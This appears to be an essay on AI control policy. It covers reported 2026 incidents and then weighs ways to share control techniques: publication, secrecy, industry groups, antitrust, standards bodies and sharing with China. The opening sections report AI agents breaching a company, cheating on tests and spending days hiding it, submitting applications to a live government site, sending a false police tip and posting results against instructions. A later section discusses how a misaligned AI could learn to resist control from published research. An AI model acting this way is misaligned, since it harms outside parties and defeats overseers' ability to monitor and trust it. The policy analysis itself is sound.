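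The breach of Hugging Face alarmed politicians. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that "these are our warning shots."

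These events fit Kulveit's expectation that trouble outside the company provokes a response, and that the response may be misguided. The shutdown bill, for example, covers only incidents outside structured testing, although the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

Other evidence from the same months favours Greenblatt. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and had spent days trying to hide the cheating (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter called the breach "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. Someone who saw only the damage at Hugging Face would have missed most of what the agents were doing.

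In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing. Hoefer writes that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Yet the White House's new AI task force responded to the company's disclosures by saying that developers must report incidents immediately. A company can therefore prompt a government response by reporting a failure that did almost no damage. But these failures had reached outsiders, and politicians were already worried after July.

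Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't notice until late September. If a company takes two months to notice an action that reached a police department, it could easily take longer to notice one that never leaves the company.

The events of one summer can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how governments would have responded if OpenAI had stopped the July breach and reported the attempt in full. OpenAI did report a milder episode, in which a model posted a result publicly against instructions. But it disclosed its part in the breach only a day later, so no one can separate any reaction to the milder episode from the reaction to the breach.

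Some of the legislation also predates the breach, including a reporting bill introduced on 25 June and described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combines fear of rogue agents with objections to nearby data centres, which were also a concern for voters, who passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

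The political response is unfinished too. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the September hearing closed without agreement on next steps. The shutdown bill was still in committee in late November. In December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Democrats would have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they took control of Congress, but that President Trump bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

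## Ways to share control techniques

A developer that works out a new control technique can publish it in full, keep it secret, announce the results without the working details, share the method with a few companies, or give it to a standards body or a government. Its choice affects which developers get faster, which get safer, and how many outsiders can check whether the method works.

### Five options

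| Way of sharing | Who gains speed | Who gains safety | Outside scrutiny lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Any developer that was holding its models back | Any developer with the staff to apply the method | None |
| Results without working detail | Strong developers that can rebuild the method, and any developer that the results reassure | Mainly the strong developers, after a delay | Outsiders can read the claim but can't repeat the test |
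| Selected companies | The members | The members and people exposed to their models | Academics, other companies and the public can't check the method |
| Standards body or government | Developers that the body admits or regulates | Possibly the most developers, if the body checks how they apply the method | The body's own experts replace most outside reviewers |
| Secrecy | The inventor | The inventor | Nearly all |

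Outside scrutiny matters because a developer can easily miss a flaw in its own safeguard. Before OpenAI restarted its training in October, two outside reviewers found several weaknesses in its internal systems. Full publication lets many more people review a safeguard. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects most of the world's financial transactions, was selected through an open competition in which researchers everywhere could look for weaknesses in the candidates.

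Publishing only the results may encourage less cautious developers to take more risks without giving them the details they need to build good safeguards. For example, a developer that reads that a rival's monitor caught 80% of misbehaviour might build a crude copy and relax the limits on its own models, even though the copy offers little protection.

Sharing a technique only with selected companies keeps it away from developers that might abuse it, but those developers are often the ones that need it most. Suppose two careful developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and three less cautious ones each have a 4% chance, for an expected total of 0.14 accidents a year. A technique that halves the risk of each task lowers this total to 0.13 if only the careful pair has it, and to 0.07 if all five have it and use their models as much as before. But if the three less cautious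 developers also triple their use of their models, the total rises to 0.19. Restricting the technique to the careful pair is therefore safer only if the others would more than double their use in response, leaving aside any effect on the race.

A standards body could make that response less likely by attaching conditions, such as an audit of how much of its agents' work a developer monitors. It could also provide a service instead of a method, by testing a developer's safeguards and telling it which ones failed without sharing the tests. This would make the developer safer, though passing would still encourage it to use its models more. Governments and telecommunications companies made a similar choice when they built the first global satellite network in the 1960s. They taught many countries to build ground stations but limited launches to a small group, because launch sites could also be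 used for missiles.

Keeping a control technique secret protects the inventor's lead until someone else discovers or steals it. That may be useful if the inventor is careful and uses the lead to work on safety. But in the meantime, every other developer goes without the safeguard, and the inventor has to find all of its own mistakes.

A company can also use these options in sequence. It might show a technique to outside reviewers first, then to a few rivals, and publish it six months later.

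### The call to publish less

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI have urged safety researchers to publish much less. They think researchers publish by habit, without asking whether their work will help companies build more capable AI. They also think withholding ideas is worthwhile if the ideas are reasonably good, even if they aren't better than everyone else's.

One reply is based on an estimate that more than ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety, and assumes that the two groups are equally able. Under those assumptions, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it full time. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and this slowed safety research by half, the slowdown would be proportionally much larger than that speedup.

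The first figure is correct on its assumptions. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, moving all the safety researchers to capabilities work would increase the number of capabilities researchers by 10%, or by less if the ratio is higher. Output would grow by a smaller percentage if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. For instance, if output grew with the square root of the head count, it would rise by about 5%. Safety researchers who publish also don't work on capabilities full time. If a fifth of their work helped capabilities, it would add only about 2%.

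The 50% figure is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the aim is to finish the necessary safety research before AI becomes too dangerous, secrecy helps only if it slows capabilities research by a larger percentage than it slows safety research. For secrecy to break even when it halves safety research, each safety researcher's published work would have to add as much to capabilities as ten capabilities researchers do, which is very implausible. If secrecy slowed safety research by only 5%, each safety researcher's published work would have to add a little over half as much as one capabilities researcher does.

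Averages can also understate the effect of a few very influential papers. Critics of the head count point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in their view let OpenAI turn strange text predictors into a generally useful product. Others doubt that this example supports the critics' claim. The person who made the head count accepts that safety researchers could speed up AI a lot if their work increased profit and capability more than research aimed directly at them, but doesn't think it does.

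The head count is also a less reliable measure of how much research each side does, now that agents do much of the work at companies such as OpenAI.

A control paper can also speed up capabilities research just by letting developers use models they distrust, however many people wrote the paper. In the earlier example, a developer that had been keeping AI away from a tenth of its research did that research about 9% faster overall once it had a safeguard. If every developer gained that much, withholding the technique would slow capabilities research by about 8%, at least until others discovered it. If withholding it also slowed safety research by about 8%, the two effects could cancel out.

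A ban on publishing would probably harm safety far more than that. Sharing a technique only among the main safety teams might do less harm. The head count is therefore a good argument against a general call to stop publishing, but a much weaker one against restricting a particular control technique.

Another reply is that the extra time gained through secrecy helps only if someone uses it well, and safety research would produce much less if nobody could build on anyone else's work. Supporters of secrecy could use the time to press for regulation, but publishing has helped bring academics into the field, and their support has mattered for policy. Visible advances in AI have also been one of the main reasons politicians have been willing to act, so slowing AI might slow regulation.

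### AI systems as readers

A philosopher makes a separate argument in *Philosophical Studies* that if a misaligned AI could learn from public work on how to control it, that work might help it resist control. The philosopher adds that open discussion of control could make humanity look threatening to such an AI. Other considerations may outweigh these reasons for silence, and the philosopher leaves open whether researchers should stop discussing control openly. The same reasoning applies less directly to alignment research.

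The concern about resistance is the more practical of the two, but withholding a technique from the public doesn't prevent the model from finding it. A company's agents work on its code and documents, so they might come across an unpublished safeguard. A developer can also publish a technique and leave the paper out of its own training data, although other developers may not bother.

How much a model could learn also depends on what the paper contains. A good control technique should still work when the model knows its general design, but the exact tests and settings a company uses are more sensitive. A developer could publish the design and supporting evidence, show those specifics only to trusted reviewers, and keep most of the benefit of outside scrutiny.

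Whether published control research might provoke an AI is much harder to assess, because it depends on how a future system would interpret that research. Years of such discussion are already public, so ending publication now would change little of what a system could read.

### What American companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the first three were using it to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs without permission. American officials estimate that this costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copying, but no such reason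 to cooperate on safeguards that mainly protect other people. Even so, they shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

Cooperation on safety has since grown. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this with aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. He also said that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. It is unclear how much of the joint work concerns control.

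OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour in the other's commercially available models and would keep none of the data. They had not completed the deal by 22 September.

A deal that let companies test each other's commercial models from outside would spread few control techniques. The tester would learn how a rival's model behaves, but wouldn't see the monitors and reviewers that oversee the rival's internal agents. It also couldn't test a model that the rival uses only for its own research. These limits protect trade secrets and make the deal easier to sign. To check internal safeguards, the companies would have to give each other much deeper access or rely on a third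 party that both trust.

### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from combining in ways that unreasonably restrain trade. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from July 2026, explains how safety work can come close to doing this. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models also influences whether and when a competitor's model can meet it. Courts ask whether a collaboration stays reasonably tied to its stated purpose and whether its members have shaped the standards to suit themselves, and they can rule against companies even when their concern for safety is sincere.

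The antitrust risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. If one developer gives another the code for a monitor, both can still compete on price, quality and release dates, but an agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone has the monitor would limit competition directly. Such an agreement would do more to stop a control technique from speeding up a race, though it may also be harder to defend in court.

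Companies have little official guidance. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew guidelines that had described some collaborations as safe from enforcement. They took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one by July.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies, beyond asking for guidance, had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The term "moat-digging" implies that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

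A narrower exemption may have a better chance. Kitson described a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly included in a defence bill, that would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Information about an agent that breaks into computer systems might qualify, but many control techniques, such as ways to detect sabotaged research, don't obviously fit these categories. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still arguing over what the final defence bill should contain.

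A US law protects companies that share signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would keep it in force until 2035. Congress wrote the law to address attacks on computer networks, so it may not cover a company that shares how it supervises its own models.

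### A standards body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July, suggesting that the industry pay for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

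*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the most detailed account of the plan in the Chinese press. The proposed body would support outside testing before models are deployed, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. That last task could help control techniques spread. If a company has promised to monitor its agents, for example, a standard could specify how much of their work to cover and how quickly to respond to an alert, and a certified auditor could check that the company met it.

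The planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some planners doubt it has the resources to test increasingly complex systems. It was also unclear what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules.

The body's membership may matter even more. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. The three founders have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety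 index, so a body that mainly served them would spread control techniques among the developers least likely to lack them.

Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the body will include them on its founders' terms. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Publishing the standards, and the techniques needed to meet them, would partly address this complaint, because a small company could then comply without asking a rival for help. It would also make the techniques available to developers that never joined the body.

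The body was apparently still only a plan in early December. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed a regulator modelled on FINRA among the ideas people had proposed. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to create a new expert agency.

Congress has not settled on an approach either. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, with no consensus on which could pass. Lau and colleagues note that a revised version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Such a law could let a government agency see how developers control their internal agents, including developers that would never volunteer this information.

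In November, six countries and a different group of ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to follow common technical standards, allow some independent testing and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral among the signatories. Mistral came last in the safety index, so it has much to learn from the others. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

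OpenAI has proposed international standards that are more relevant to control. Rai reports that these would include requirements for human oversight of automated AI research and shared benchmarks for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Developers could use a shared benchmark to find out that their safeguards were inadequate and then look for better ones, which could spread some of the benefit of a control technique without spreading the technique itself. OpenAI doesn't want the standards to become licensing requirements automatically, so a less cautious developer could fail the benchmark and continue anyway unless its own government intervened.

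### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge on condition that a rival gives something up. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who helped build the earlier model of racing states, examine this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from July 2022. Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries agree not to pursue nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Alliances that offered nuclear protection also helped keep that number low. Some critics think the civilian help has spread weapons technology.

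In the model, two states do research over many periods without knowing when the race will end. Each advance brings an immediate benefit, but some technologies turn out to harm both sides once a state deploys them. The first state to reach transformative AI wins a large prize at the other's expense. Under the bargain, the laggard stays out of one line of research and receives some of the leader's discoveries. The two sides no longer spend money duplicating discoveries. The laggard also gets technology that the leader has already tested, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

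Neither side could trust a deal in which the leader simply paid the laggard to stay out of the race, though the leader might prefer one. If the leader paid in instalments, it would pull further ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

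The gap between the leader and the laggard matters because both have to prefer the deal. When ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out. When those advances are lucrative and the prize for winning is large, even a distant laggard has reason to keep going, and the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. But a laggard that has almost caught up has too good a chance of winning to give up.

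A simplified example with invented numbers shows both limits. Suppose winning is worth 100 to either side, and the laggard also gains a net 5 from its research whether or not it wins. The leader can share a fixed package of knowledge, which would be worth 25 to the laggard and leave the leader 10 worse off.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's value from racing | Leader's expected loss from a race | Result |
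|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | The leader won't pay 10 to avoid a loss of 5, so they race |
| 15% | 20 | 15 | Both prefer the bargain |
| 30% | 35 | 30 | The laggard won't give up 35 for 25, so they race |

With these numbers, the bargain works only when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 20%. The example leaves out the full model's repeated dealings, which deter both sides from cheating.

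A leading developer can't use a published safeguard to bargain with a laggard, because the laggard already has it and the leader can't take it back. The leader could still offer help that papers can't provide, such as experienced staff to install a monitor or regular assistance in refitting it to new models. Safeguards need refitting often, so the leader could withhold that assistance if the laggard broke the agreement.

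Withholding control techniques would be a weak threat against a laggard that broke an agreement to stop racing. If the laggard raced with inadequate safeguards, it would endanger the leader too, so the leader would have good reason to keep helping, and the laggard would know this. Control techniques might also help the laggard do the research it had agreed to give up, if that research relied on untrusted models. The leader would probably do better to give safeguards away and trade knowledge that is valuable outside the race, such as advances in medical AI.

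Each side would also need to know whether the other was complying. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They also suggest that a leader can usually hide its discoveries only if it doesn't profit from them by turning them into products. This is less reassuring for AI research, because a company can gain a great deal from a model it uses internally and never sells.

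The draft suggests that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A company could publish control techniques on similar terms, for example by releasing everything more than six months old. The company would keep a short lead without asking anything of its rivals, but they would go without its newest safeguards for six months.

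### Sharing with China

The American research organisation RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advises the United States to talk to China about AI safety but to be careful about what it shares. For example, a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train the model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers that can't buy the most advanced chips.

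The commentary also warns about risk compensation. Sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could let Chinese organisations move faster on AI. If operators can control AI more reliably, it is more likely to be used in military systems and other critical roles, where it might still be unreliable enough to cause a crisis.

RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management, incident reporting and the levels of capability that should cause alarm. The United States might also learn from China, whose three existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting when RAND published its advice in January 2025. These discussions could also build relationships that make closer cooperation possible later. RAND concedes that some nontechnical topics could also encourage developers to move faster, but discussing them would reveal fewer technical secrets.

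One objection to delaying China's access to control techniques is that its skilled researchers will discover most of them anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress became much faster. The case for delay is weaker if a technique also prevents accidents that could spread beyond China's borders, because China would spend those months with less protection.

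RAND's advice is easier to apply to meetings and joint projects than to papers, because Chinese developers can read a public paper as soon as American ones can. An American company could keep a technique from them only by keeping it from most of the world's researchers, including those who might find its flaws. A government can still usefully distinguish between publishing a method and sending experts to help a rival apply it.

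Bucknall and colleagues go further than RAND by including verification, a technical area, among those they recommend for cooperation between rivals. Rivals could use verification research to check whether each other's agents are properly monitored without seeing the models or their work. Any agreement to trade knowledge for restraint, or to share a safeguard only with companies that apply it properly, would need the same tools.
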